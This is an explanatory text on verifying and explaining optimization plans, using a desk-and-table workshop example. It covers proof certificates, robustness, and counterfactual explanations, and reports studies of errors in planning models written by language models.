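The optimality gap is the difference in value between that plan and the proven limit. Suppose the optimizer stops on the original workshop problem with a plan of 55 desks and 45 tables, worth 3,550, after proving a limit of 3,600. The gap is 50 out of 3,600, or about 1.4 percent. Further searching could gain at most that much, and the true loss may be smaller. In the redesigned workshop, the same plan of 30 desks and 70 tables has a gap of 0.15 percent before the split and zero after it.

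### Proofs that another program can check

The gap shown on a screen still comes from the optimizer itself. To make it checkable, the optimizer can write a proof log, a file that records each step of its argument for a separate program to verify. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a proof log format called VIPR for problems with whole-number decisions. A VIPR file states the problem and then lists inequalities, each of which follows from earlier ones by simple steps like those above. The format is simple enough that people can write their own checkers without knowing how optimizers work. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023) built a checker that turns the whole file into a logical formula and passes it to a different kind of solver.

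Few planners can get such a file from the software they use. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), virtually all optimizers for these problems round numbers as they calculate and tolerate small errors, so they cannot produce certificates that others can verify. SCIP is a widely used academic optimizer, and version 10.0 was its first to offer users an exact mode without these tolerances. The mode covers only problems with linear constraints and a linear objective.

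Proof logging is more advanced for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a nurse works a given shift. The simplest of these are SAT problems, which ask whether any set of choices satisfies a list of logical conditions. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) reports that the main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required proof logs for several years, but that the logs are still fairly uncommon in MaxSAT, the optimization version. The paper favours proof logs over the more direct approach of proving the solver itself correct.

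VeriPB is a proof format for yes-or-no decisions under constraints with numerical weights. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) shows how two solvers working on one problem can jointly produce a single VeriPB proof. *PBLean* (2026) brings these proofs into Lean, a program that mathematicians use to check theorems. CakePB is a checker whose own code comes with a proof of correctness.

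With checkers this strong, it hardly matters who wrote the optimizer. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes SAT solvers that software wrote. When such a solver reports that a problem has no solution, the result counts only after VeriPB and then CakePB have verified the proof, so nobody has to read the solver's code.

### A valid proof about the wrong problem

A VIPR certificate applies only to the problem written at the top of its file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a programming error can make that problem differ from the one someone meant to solve. The project, which used an optimizer to study the conjecture, therefore added a separate program to check the input. This was possible because the conjecture has an exact mathematical statement, which a company's goals usually lack.

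The workshop's certificate has the same limitation. It remains valid even if the model omits the 50 promised tables. Adding the promise changes the dual values. The new best plan leaves 10 units of wood unused, so another unit of wood is worth nothing, while another unit of assembly time is worth 40. An owner who relied on the old certificate might pay 8 for wood that the workshop can't use.

In *Automation and Validation*, a post on his blog, John D. Cook describes looking into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program. He found that the formally verified software was based on unrealistic assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to have a proof checker fail.

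### Optimal plans that fail when the data are slightly wrong

An optimal plan often uses everything a constraint allows, which leaves no room for error in the data. If a desk in the original workshop needs 2.02 units of wood instead of 2, the plan of 60 desks and 40 tables needs 161.2 units, but only 160 are available.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this effect in 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of test cases. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01 percent in the uncertain numbers could make the optimal plan violate a constraint by more than 50 percent. A later book, *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, also reports these results.

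In one of these problems, PILOT4, the book examines a constraint that requires a total of at least 23.4. The optimal plan reaches this by adding one term of about 104,958 and subtracting others that sum to about 104,935. If the true values of the subtracted terms are all 0.1 percent higher than estimated, the total falls by about 105, more than four times the required amount. In the book's tests, random changes of up to 0.1 percent in the uncertain numbers made the plan break the constraint about half the time.

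These percentages can exaggerate the practical harm because they compare the shortfall with a small requirement rather than with the large quantities on either side. Whether a shortfall of 105 matters depends on what the constraint represents. Either way, a feasibility checker using the original data would pass the plan.

The remedy, robust optimization, requires the plan to obey its constraints for every value of the data within a stated range. If the workshop allows for desks that need up to 2.02 units of wood, its best plan is 58 desks and 42 tables, for 3,580, a loss of less than 1 percent. In the NETLIB problems, protecting against errors of 0.1 percent also worsened the objective by less than 1 percent in every case. But *Democratizing Optimization with Generative AI* (Simchi-Levi, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies rarely use such methods and that planners ask "what if"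 questions instead. A reviewer can easily do something similar by running the feasibility checker a thousand times with slightly different data and counting how often the plan fails.

### Nearly the same cost, different winners

A small optimality gap is also weak evidence of how a plan treats the people it affects. In some American electricity markets, an operator decides each day which generators will run the next day, aiming for the lowest total cost. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, used offers from 276 generators in New England to find the optimal schedule, which cost about $8.07 million. They compared it with 11 schedules from an older method, each of which cost between 0.53 and 1.82 percent more.

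Each of the 11 schedules changed the surplus of at least 109 generators, where surplus means revenue minus the costs stated in the generator's offer. Some generators that were off in the optimal schedule ran at a loss. The schedules also changed electricity prices, which affected generators whose output stayed the same.

| Extra cost over the optimal schedule | Generators with a different surplus |
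|---|---|
| 0.53% | 112 |
| 0.64% | 109 |
| 1.21% | 141 |
| 1.82% | 128 |

Reducing the gap did not reliably reduce the number of generators affected. The count includes every change, however small, and the simplified market model leaves out transmission network limits. Payments that guarantee generators their stated costs reduced the differences but did not remove them.

Even a proof of optimality would not fully settle whether a plan is acceptable, because two schedules can tie for the lowest cost and still pay generators differently. The objective contains only the total cost, so it ranks them equally. If it matters how much each generator is paid, someone has to add that to the planning model or compare several nearly equal plans before choosing.

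### When a language model writes the planning model

Language models can now turn a plain description of a problem into a planning model and the code to solve it. *SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes failures that the user notices at once, because the code crashes or the solver finds no feasible plan, from those in which the code runs but returns an answer to a different problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that only 21 to 31 percent of failures are pure coding errors, which a solver's error messages can help fix. Better training may raise the share of failures that are hard to notice. *PEARL* (2026) found that training a model to work with a solver fixed many of the crashes, so most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but had the mathematics wrong.

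Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures in *ReLoop*. For instance, a planning model that leaves out spoilage can schedule the sale of expired food, and the solver will still report the plan as optimal. They tested language models on 190 problems about ordering and storing retail stock, most with 10 to 30 interacting constraints. Code from DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible plan for 91.1 percent of the problems but the right answer for only 0.5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 72.1 and 22.6 percent.

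Newer models do much better, though on different tasks. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, with the client's original requirements and data. The models could question a simulated client, and hidden programs then checked each plan against the real requirements. The share of feasible plans ranged from 45 percent for Hy3 to 88 percent for Grok 4.6. Feasible plans scored on average between 97 and 101 percent of what the human experts had achieved. The models therefore optimized about as well as the experts, and fell short mainly because their plans broke the client's rules. A reviewer who checked the plans only against the models' own constraints would have missed any rule that a model had left out or misread.

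How a model writes its solution also matters. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 types of planning problem and puzzle. Each model wrote either its own search program or only the constraints and objective, leaving the search to an established solver. The table gives the share of returned answers that passed an independent check.

| What the model wrote | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
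|---|---|---|---|
| Its own search program in Python | 60.9% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| A planning model in Python | 83.9% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| A planning model in MiniZinc, a specialized language | 88.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

The models returned fewer answers in MiniZinc, so the Python planning models solved the most problems overall. All 750 wrong answers examined from the Python planning models came from mistakes in translating the description. In 38 percent, the model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In 16 percent, it had substituted a famous problem for the one described.

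### Tests for a planning model with no answer key

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the right answer to compare with. A second language model asked to review the first may misread the description in the same way. Lian and colleagues instead change the data and check how the solver's result changes. Suppose a language model forgot the workshop's wood constraint, and the solver's best plan is 100 desks, for a profit of 4,000. Cutting the wood supply to almost nothing should sharply reduce the profit, but it stays at 4,000, which shows that the constraint is missing.

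The program raises a warning when such a change moves the objective by less than 5 percent. On one set of fairly simple problems, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 percent. On the retail problems, the share of exactly right answers stayed at 31.1 percent even with the whole system in use. Most of the remaining errors were consistent but mistaken versions of the entire problem, which respond plausibly to changes.

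The 5 percent rule can also raise false alarms. If the workshop has a million screws and each piece of furniture needs ten, losing 99.9 percent of the screws changes nothing, even in a correct model. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) found that their reimplementation of this kind of test flagged 54.9 percent of correct models. They also built tests from facts that must hold for any correct model, such as the fact that more wood can never reduce the best profit. These tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1 percent of the main types of planted error.

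Li and Hai also proved that some errors escape such tests. If the planning model doubles the wood that each desk needs, having more wood still helps and needing more wood per desk still hurts, so changing one number at a time does not reveal the error. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on knowing what each number in the description means. When a language model had to infer these meanings, the tests flagged some planning models that had given the right answer, and only 23.2 percent of those flags pointed to a real defect. A further check removed most of the false flags.

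Another approach checks whether the mathematics a language model writes matches its code. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use a solver to search for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. If no such plan exists, and both versions rank the plans in the same order, they describe the same problem. Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, repairs based on this check raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2 to 88.2 percent. But only 40.2 percent both matched and gave the correct answer, so nearly half of all pairs matched but gave a wrong answer. The system can also test both versions against requirements taken from the original description, when it can translate them.

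*SAC-Opt* reconstructs the requirements from the code and compares them with the original ones, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 percent on seven sets of problems. *VeriSimpl* (2026) uses the solver to create simplified versions of the problem as tests, and flags planning models in which confidence is high so that people can focus on the rest.

All these methods start from the written description, so if it leaves out a promise of 50 tables, the language model has to ask the client to find out. In the consulting tasks, the models asked between 87 and 98 percent of their questions before writing any solver code. The few later questions were sometimes more productive. When Hy4 Preview asked about a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, 71 percent of the questions led to a confirmed fix, compared with at most 37 percent of any model's early questions.

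## Asking why the plan is not otherwise

A plan can pass every check and still surprise the person who has to approve it. The workshop's owner knows that a desk earns more than a table, so when the optimizer proposes 60 desks and 40 tables, she may well ask "why not 70 desks?" Customers of DecisionBrain, a French company that sells planning software, ask similar questions about their mobile workers. *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?", asked by someone who had noticed that Ellen's route passed close to task 27. Answering takes a while because someone must first understand the customer's problem and the plan.

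The owner has a particular alternative in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it, so describing how the optimizer searched would not help her much. A contrastive explanation compares the plan with that alternative, for example by showing how much less profit the alternative would make. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the planning model that would have produced the plan she expected.

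### What 70 desks would cost

To find the cost, an analyst adds the constraint "at least 70 desks" and runs the optimizer again. Seventy desks use 140 units of wood, which leaves enough for 20 tables, so profit falls from 3,600 to 3,400. Each of the ten extra desks lowers profit by 20, as the 61st did. The owner can then decide whether she has reason enough to give up 200 in profit for the extra desks.

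Sometimes the second run finds no feasible plan. Eighty-one desks, for example, would need 162 units of wood, and only 160 are available. The useful answer is then the group of constraints that rules out the request.

The second run can also find a better plan. Suppose the optimizer had stopped early with 55 desks and 45 tables, and the owner asked why not 60 desks. A plan with 60 desks would earn 50 more, but the optimizer stopped before finding it. Any heuristic can miss a better plan, so asking "why not" is also an easy way to test the plan.

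Lerouge and colleagues automated this kind of answer for workforce routing. A planner picks a question from a list of templates and fills in the names and tasks. The program translates the question into a small optimization problem, works out whether the requested change is possible, and states the result in ordinary words. They aimed for answers within a few seconds, and most came fast enough for interactive use.

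### What would have to be different

The owner might instead want to know what would make 70 desks the right number. If the wood supply rose from 160 to 170 units, the best plan would be 70 desks and 30 tables, for a profit of 3,700. If the profit on a desk rose from 40 to 60, a plan with 70 desks would tie for best.

People outside the organization often need this second kind of answer. The World Food Programme uses an optimizer to choose foods that meet people's nutritional needs at the lowest cost. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* that a supplier whose product is not in the basket learns little from hearing that the model left it out. She would like to know what price cut or change in nutritional content would lead the programme to buy it. One of the three helped Philips redesign its European distribution network, and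 the managers of the centers due to close had to be told why.

Kurtz and colleagues recommend using both kinds of explanation, partly because the cost of an alternative is usually much easier to compute.

### Ties, and three kinds of counterfactual

At a profit of 60 per desk, one desk earns as much as the two tables it replaces. Making 60 desks and 40 tables therefore earns 4,800, and so does making 70 desks and 20 tables, or 80 desks and no tables. Counting only whole numbers of desks and tables, 21 plans tie for the highest profit, and 11 of them include at least 70 desks. Whether the owner gets her 70 desks depends on which of the 21 plans the optimizer happens to return.

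Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of counterfactual explanation, two of which differ only in how they treat such ties:

- A weak counterfactual explanation is a change after which at least one optimal plan has the property the questioner wants.
- A strong counterfactual explanation is a change after which every optimal plan has it.
- A relative counterfactual explanation is a change after which some feasible plan has the property and its cost is at most a chosen multiple of the present best cost. (With profits, this means at least a chosen share of the present best profit.)

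Raising the profit on a desk to 60 is a weak explanation for "at least 70 desks" but not a strong one, since the old plan with 60 desks is still among the best. Any profit above 60, even 60.001, gives a strong explanation, because making 80 desks and no tables becomes the only best plan. There is therefore no smallest strong change. If the owner wants exactly 70 desks, no desk profit gives a strong explanation, because the best plan jumps from 60 desks to 80. The extra wood avoids both problems, since with 170 units the only best plan is 70 desks and 30 tables.

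If the food supplier cuts her price to the reported point where her product ties with a competitor's, she might still sell nothing. The result could even change later because the programme had switched to a different algorithm.

The relative kind suits an owner who would accept 70 desks as long as she is no worse off, even if 70 isn't the best choice. The table shows how the two plans compare as the wood supply grows.

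| Wood | Best profit | Best profit with at least 70 desks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 200 |
| 165 | 3,650 | 3,550 | 100 |
| 167 | 3,670 | 3,610 | 60 |
| 170 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 0 |

With 167 units of wood, she could make 70 desks and earn slightly more than the current 3,600, though an optimizer not required to make 70 would make 67 and earn 3,670. She could also make 70 desks without extra wood if she accepted a 6 percent loss.

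The difference between weak and strong also applies to plans that are sequences of actions. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) gives the example of a delivery truck at a depot whose driver is at a coffee shop, with no way to walk between them. No plan can work, and one minimal fix is to start the driver at the depot. After that change, only some of the valid plans return the truck to the depot at the end of the day. A user who wants every valid plan to do so needs a further change, such as adding the return to the goal.

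### How a computer finds the smallest change

Finding a counterfactual explanation means solving one optimization problem inside another, which mathematicians call bilevel optimization. The inner problem is to find the best plan for a given change to the data. The outer problem is to find the smallest change for which that plan has the desired property.

When a planning model has linear constraints and allows fractional quantities, the computer can replace the inner problem with a certificate. It searches together for new data, a plan, and two multipliers that prove the plan is optimal. With 170 units of wood, the multipliers 20 and 10 cap earnings at 20 × 100 + 10 × 170 = 3,700, which is what 70 desks and 30 tables earn.

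This resembles the inverse optimization that analysts use on past decisions, and the calculation would often be easy if the owner named a complete plan. But she has asked only for 70 desks, so the computer has to choose the number of tables too. It also has to multiply two unknowns, the wood supply and a multiplier, to get the limit in the certificate. Kurtz and colleagues show that the valid changes can form separate regions, so a search that improves its answer in small steps may settle in the wrong one. They found that this made weak and strong explanations hard to compute. Relative explanations need no proof that the plan is the best, and on the NETLIB test problems, computing them took about as long as solving the original problem.

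Whole-number decisions make explanations considerably harder to find, because simple multipliers may no longer prove that a plan is the best. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that finding weak or strong explanations is then harder, under standard assumptions, than whole-number optimization itself, even if every decision is yes or no and only one constraint can change. Intuitively, showing a plan worth at least 3,500 is enough to prove that one exists, but proving that a certain change would make 70 desks optimal also requires showing that no other plan would then be better.

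The search is fairly simple if only the wood supply can change. A program can try 161 and 159 units, then 162 and 158, and so on. For each amount, it solves the problem once without a desk requirement and once with at least 70 desks, and it stops when the two profits match. In the table above, that happens at 170 units. Solving two whole-number problems for each amount can be slow for a large plan. The search is much harder when the other numbers in a constraint can also change. Engelhardt and colleagues tested their exact methods on knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They could find the smallest change for up to 40 items within a few hours. A driver's route is a larger problem, with 150 stops and many constraints instead of the single weight limit.

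In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) approximate the smallest change instead of finding it exactly. They solve the problem for many random changes to the data and record whether the best plan has the wanted property. They use these results to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the data that predicts whether a given change would work. Finding the smallest change that the tree predicts would work is much faster than solving the original problem.

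The tree places its tests at points where a smallest change can stop. Goerigk and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that if such a change alters a constraint, it stops where some plan meets that constraint exactly, and if it alters the objective, it stops where two plans tie. In the workshop, 70 desks and 30 tables need exactly 170 units, and the plans tie when the desk profit is exactly 60. On knapsack problems and on choosing sites for facilities, Goerigk and colleagues' method found good explanations much faster than the alternatives they tried. A reviewer can confirm that a proposed change works by running the optimizer on the changed data, but this doesn't rule out a smaller change.

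### Why a cheap generator stood idle

In Britain's electricity market, the system operator sometimes passes over a cheap generator and uses a more expensive one. People in the industry call this a "skip", and the operator is under pressure to explain these decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) explains a skip by finding the smallest change in electricity demand that would have led the optimizer to use the skipped generator.

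One of their examples is a network with five connection points and five generators, each able to produce 500 megawatts. The cheapest generator produces only 234, and someone asks why it isn't producing at least 400. The answer is that it would have if demand at one connection point had been 190 megawatts instead of 140. The extra demand helps because power spreads over all the lines in a network, and this relieves a crowded line that was limiting the cheapest generator. That line did not have the highest dual value, so an engineer who went by dual values alone would probably have looked in the wrong place.

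In a second example, an expensive, fast generator covers the morning peak and a cheaper, slower one covers the evening. The slower generator could not increase its output fast enough to match the steep rise in demand between 6 and 8 a.m., so the optimizer used the fast one. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 megawatts lower, the optimizer would have used the cheaper generator in the morning too. That small change in demand would have altered the schedule between 5 a.m. and 2 p.m.

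Fritz and Bukhsh then created 200 questions for each of nine test networks, about generators running well below their usual level, and allowed ten minutes per question. Their exact method answered every question on the seven smaller networks, 153 on the network with 118 connection points, and none on the network with 300. A faster method used records of earlier solutions and assumed that any constraint that had always been tight, or never been tight, would stay that way. It answered all 200 questions on every network, taking about seven seconds on average for the largest. The changes it found were sometimes larger than necessary, averaging 21 percent of peak demand on a network with 30 connection points, against 6 percent for the exact method.

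A control room could more simply look up the most similar past case in which the generator ran as expected. On the largest network, the computed changes were on average less than 2 percent as large as the difference from that past case. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the computed explanations, because the past cases were random demand patterns, and real days resemble one another more closely.

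Nobody can now lower demand at seven this morning, so these answers help an engineer find the cause more than fix it. The owner of an idle generator might prefer to know what price to offer. Fritz and Bukhsh say their method could vary the generators' offers instead of demand, but they did not test this or try any of the explanations on people.

### Explaining a rejected satellite order

An Earth observation satellite takes images that customers order, stores them, and sends them down when it passes over a ground station. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that explains to operators why the satellite's schedule leaves out an order. The system forces the order into the schedule and runs the optimizer again. If a feasible schedule exists, the operator learns which other orders the schedule would have to drop and how much value it would lose. If none exists, the system removes constraints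 one at a time to find a small group that blocks the order.

Khan also proposes looking for the easiest change that would get the order into the plan, using only things an operator controls. The operator could accept a cloud forecast of 28 percent instead of 20, book another pass over a ground station, keep less storage in reserve, or give the order a higher priority. These changes take different amounts of effort, since accepting more cloud requires only a decision, while the operator has to arrange an extra ground station pass with another organization.

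For the test, Khan set up three satellites, ten orders and one ground station in Svalbard, in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never passed within reach of Svalbard, and the third had too little free storage. The optimizer scheduled one order and rejected two because others were worth more. The remaining seven could not fit at all. The system identified 15 constraints blocking them, and further runs confirmed that each was necessary to the conflict. When Khan removed the obstacles it had identified, all seven orders could be scheduled.

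He compared this with a program that only inspects the finished schedule and gives the most plausible reason. Two of the seven orders were blocked by storage alone, but this program also listed the missing ground station contact as a cause, so an operator might have paid for a contact that would not help. Three other orders had two obstacles each, one for each type of satellite, and the program found only one obstacle for each order. Khan considers this the more serious failure. In this test, though, removing either obstacle would have been enough, so the incomplete answer would still have worked, but the operator might have missed a cheaper option.

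Khan works for the company that developed the system, and built this one small case to bring out such differences. He also judged the other program against the system's own answers, though the checks described above support them. The test did not include the search for the cheapest change, and no operators took part. Still, the experiment shows that a reason someone infers from the finished plan can sound sensible and be wrong. Rerunning the optimizer tests whether the reason holds in the planning model.

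### Do people plan better with explanations?

The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022). Participants recruited online worked on three planning tasks: delivering parcels with limited fuel, driving a family to its afternoon activities, and collecting data with a rover on Mars. Each task had 13 to 15 desirable properties, such as shopping before sports, that could not all hold at once. Participants chose which properties to insist on, received a plan, and tried again. Each property was worth points, and more points meant a larger bonus.

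Half of the participants could also ask why a plan lacked some property. Someone who asked "Why can I not go shopping before sports?" would learn that doing so meant not taking a child to the music school. If there was no conflict, the answer was that the plan could have that property too.

Each task had 100 people, 50 with explanations and 50 without. In the family task, those with explanations had significantly better plans throughout the half hour. In the parcel task, their plans became better than the others' after about 15 minutes. In the rover task, they were quicker at first, but the others caught up and the final difference was not significant. Among people who had already used the tool in an earlier task, explanations seemed to help more with the rover, but that difference was not significant either.

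Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the rover task, where the explanations made no clear difference to the result. A reviewer's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it improves decisions. Another weakness of the experiment is that Eifler and colleagues dropped people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but had no way of dropping similar people from the other group. If those who asked nothing were also less motivated, some of the explanation group's advantage comes from dropping them.

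The participants were not professional planners. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier paper by the same team with 40 people per task, says that NASA employees would have been ideal for the rover task but could not be used for administrative reasons. The points also made the tasks somewhat artificial, because an optimizer could have maximized them, whereas in practice "why not" questions are most useful when people are still working out what they want. An even earlier pilot, described in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), did use planning researchers, but only six. The three who had explanations reached slightly better plans in fewer attempts.

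Studies closer to real workplaces have measured other things. Lerouge and colleagues worked with real client questions but report computing times, so we don't know whether Ellen's planner would make better schedules with their tool. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) describes a system that explains to employees why a schedule does not meet their preferences. In a study at the bank J.P. Morgan, people liked its explanations better than ones written by humans. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) presents a tool that explains to planners why a change they made by hand is good or bad. A study with industry experts suggested that it could be useful. We still know little about whether explanations like these improve professional planners' decisions.

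### Which smallest change?

The owner's question about 70 desks has more answers than the two given so far.

| Change | Size | Best plan afterwards | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood supply from 160 to 170 | +6% | 70 desks, 30 tables | 3,700 |
| Wood per desk from 2 to about 1.86 | −7% | 70 desks, 30 tables | 3,700 |
| Assembly time from 100 to 90 | −10% | 70 desks, 20 tables | 3,400 |
| Profit per desk from 40 to 60 | +50% | Tie between 60 and 80 desks | 4,800 |

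The change in the wood supply is the smallest in percentage terms, but the change in wood per desk, about 0.14, is by far the smallest in raw numbers. If only the two supplies can change and the computer counts units, adding 10 units of wood ties with removing 10 units of assembly time, and also with adding 5 units of wood and removing 5 of assembly time. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these, and a program that reports only the first one it finds may tell the owner that she could get her 70 desks by cutting assembly time.

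Cutting assembly time would make 70 desks optimal, but only by making the workshop worse at everything else, and profit would fall by 200. Someone has to tell the program which numbers may change, in which direction and at what cost, as Khan's list of operator actions does. The right list depends on who is asking. The owner can buy wood, while a designer might find a way to use less of it in each desk. A district that asks why it has no clinic can't do much with the answer that its population would have to be 10 percent higher, although it learns that population was the deciding factor.

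Even an answer someone can act on assumes that everything else stays the same. If the food supplier cuts her price to the level in the explanation and a competitor does the same on similar advice, the programme may still not buy from her. A supplier who knows the exact price at which she would win also has no reason to offer a lower one.

Sometimes no change is needed, because a plan with the wanted property already ties for best. Kurtz and colleagues suggest explaining the choice between tied plans by a secondary consideration outside the planning model. If there was no such consideration, the reviewer can choose the plan they prefer without worsening the objective.

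All of these answers are about the planning model. In the experiment by Eifler and colleagues, people who got no explanations could suggest what they would like to know, and 14 percent of the suggestions concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came or leave a parcel for another truck to collect. A reviewer can't learn whether the model has such a rule right from the cost of an alternative or from a smallest change.

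Suppose the planning model still omits the promise of 50 tables. According to the explanation, 10 more units of wood would make 70 desks the best plan. But the owner would need 190 units of wood and 120 units of assembly time to make 70 desks and keep the promise. She might still notice the problem before she buys anything, because the explanation describes a plan with 70 desks and 30 tables, and reading "30 tables" could remind her of the customer waiting for 50.

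## Showing planners conflicts, prices and alternatives

The workshop's owner can change any number in her planning model, but in a large company the people who object to a plan usually control only part of it. At the manufacturer that DeJans describes, dozens of production planners kept their own spreadsheets, each covering an area such as one product line, one region or a group of suppliers. They emailed these to a coordinator, who reconciled them by hand and called a meeting to argue about the conflicts. Each cycle took weeks, and the plans seemed feasible only because nobody saw all the constraints at once.

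The optimizer needed all the constraints in one planning model, and combining them exposed contradictions that had gone unnoticed in the spreadsheets. DeJans credits the project's eventual success to tools that showed planners which constraints conflicted, how much each one worsened the plan, and which other plans were almost as good.

### Three commitments that could not all hold

In one meeting, a planner said the plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product. Another said no product could exceed 40 percent of the plant's output, and a third said the plant could make at most 1,000 units. Forty percent of 1,000 is 400, so the optimizer found no feasible plan.

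These three constraints form a conflict set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but no longer conflict if any one of them is removed.

| Constraint removed | A plan that obeys the other two |
|---|---|
| At least 600 units of the product | 400 units out of 1,000 |
| No product above 40 percent of output | 600 units out of 1,000 |
| Plant limit of 1,000 | 600 units out of 1,500 |

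Any two of the constraints are compatible, so two planners comparing theirs would have found no conflict. Under the old process, someone would have adjusted a forecast or pressured a supplier, and nobody would have noticed the contradiction.

*Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes a simple way to find a conflict set. The program drops one constraint and checks whether the others now allow a feasible plan. If they do, the conflict depends on that constraint, so the program puts it back. If they don't, the conflict exists without it, so the program discards it. After the program has tested every constraint once, those that remain form a conflict set. Suppose the plant also has enough labour for 1,600 units. Dropping the labour limit still leaves no feasible plan, so the program discards it. Dropping any of the other three makes a plan feasible, so they all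 stay.

The tests are usually quick when the constraints are linear and fractions are allowed, because each problem is similar to the one before. When decisions must be whole numbers, each test can need a full search, which makes the method very slow.

A program can also have more than one conflict set. Suppose the plant has labour for only 1,200 units. Forty percent of that is 480, so the labour limit also conflicts with the 600-unit minimum and the 40 percent rule. The method finds only one conflict set, and the order of the tests determines which. If it tests the labour limit first, it discards that limit and reports the plant limit. The company could then expand the plant and still have no feasible plan. Chinneck advises repairing one conflict, running the program again, and repeating until none are left.

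DeJans compares the optimizer to a neutral referee. He thinks it let people reconsider their commitments without anyone calling them unreasonable. The first planner eventually said that the 600 units might be flexible if some customer orders could move to the next month. But if there are several conflict sets, the order of the constraints in a file can determine whose commitment people discuss in the meeting.

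In large planning models, a conflict set can be too long to read easily. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* (an IIS is a conflict set) recommends separating the constraints a planner can change from those they can't. In its example, a plant can make 10 units of a product today, but two customers want 8 and 5. The planner can't change today's capacity, so the useful part of the conflict set is the two orders.

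Even a short conflict set doesn't show people which constraint to relax. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe their work on new school zones for San Francisco. No map could satisfy all the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance between zones. People often couldn't say how much imbalance they would accept, because that depended on what they would have to give up to reduce it.

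### What it costs to keep a rule

The manufacturer's next tool turned the constraints that planners wanted to protect into soft constraints, like the ones UPS used to keep routes close to the old pattern. Breaking a constraint by an amount s lowered the objective by p × s, where the user chose the penalty p.

Suppose the workshop's planning model includes the promise of 50 tables, and s is a plan's shortfall in tables. Beyond the first 40, each extra table replaces a desk and lowers profit by 10. With a penalty of 5 per missing table, the best plan is still 60 desks and 40 tables, because the total penalty of 50 is less than the 100 in profit lost by making 10 more tables. With a penalty of 15, the best plan is 50 desks and 50 tables. By trying several penalties, the owner can learn that keeping the promise costs her 10 per extra table, and compare this with the harm of disappointing the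 customer.

One of the manufacturer's rules, a minimum purchase from a supplier, was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle. The company had negotiated it three years earlier, when demand was different, and nobody had looked at it since. The procurement manager responsible for it said, "I had no idea that constraint was costing us that much", and removed it that afternoon. Over the following weeks, planners retired other rules in the same way.

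DeJans doesn't explain how the tool calculated these costs, and there are several ways to get them wrong. One is to treat the penalty in the optimizer's output as the cost of the rule. If the owner sets p at 1,000, the optimizer's plan keeps the promise and the penalty is zero, but keeping the promise still costs her 100 in profit.

Overlapping rules are harder to spot. Suppose the workshop has two rules, "at least 50 tables" and "at most 50 desks". Removing either one gains nothing, because the other still leads to 50 of each. Removing both gains 100. DeJans writes that a constraint the optimizer can respect without loss is "not binding anyone", but an analyst who removed these rules one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither made a difference.

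The planning model may also include a rule's cost but not its benefit. A minimum purchase might keep a supplier in business or secure priority in a shortage. Unless the model includes shortages, removing the rule looks like a gain. DeJans recognizes that many of these rules came from crises, and that a planner who had lived through one would not drop a safeguard because a model's results made it look inconvenient. He does not report whether the company later regretted removing any of the rules.

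### Plans that are almost as good

After the planners objected to the first optimal plan, the team had the optimizer return several plans within a few percent of the best. These differed in their changeovers, how much they relied on each supplier, and how they divided products between regions. The third-best plan gave up 0.3 percent of margin but avoided a bad changeover. Planners often chose plans like this because they thought the company could carry them out.

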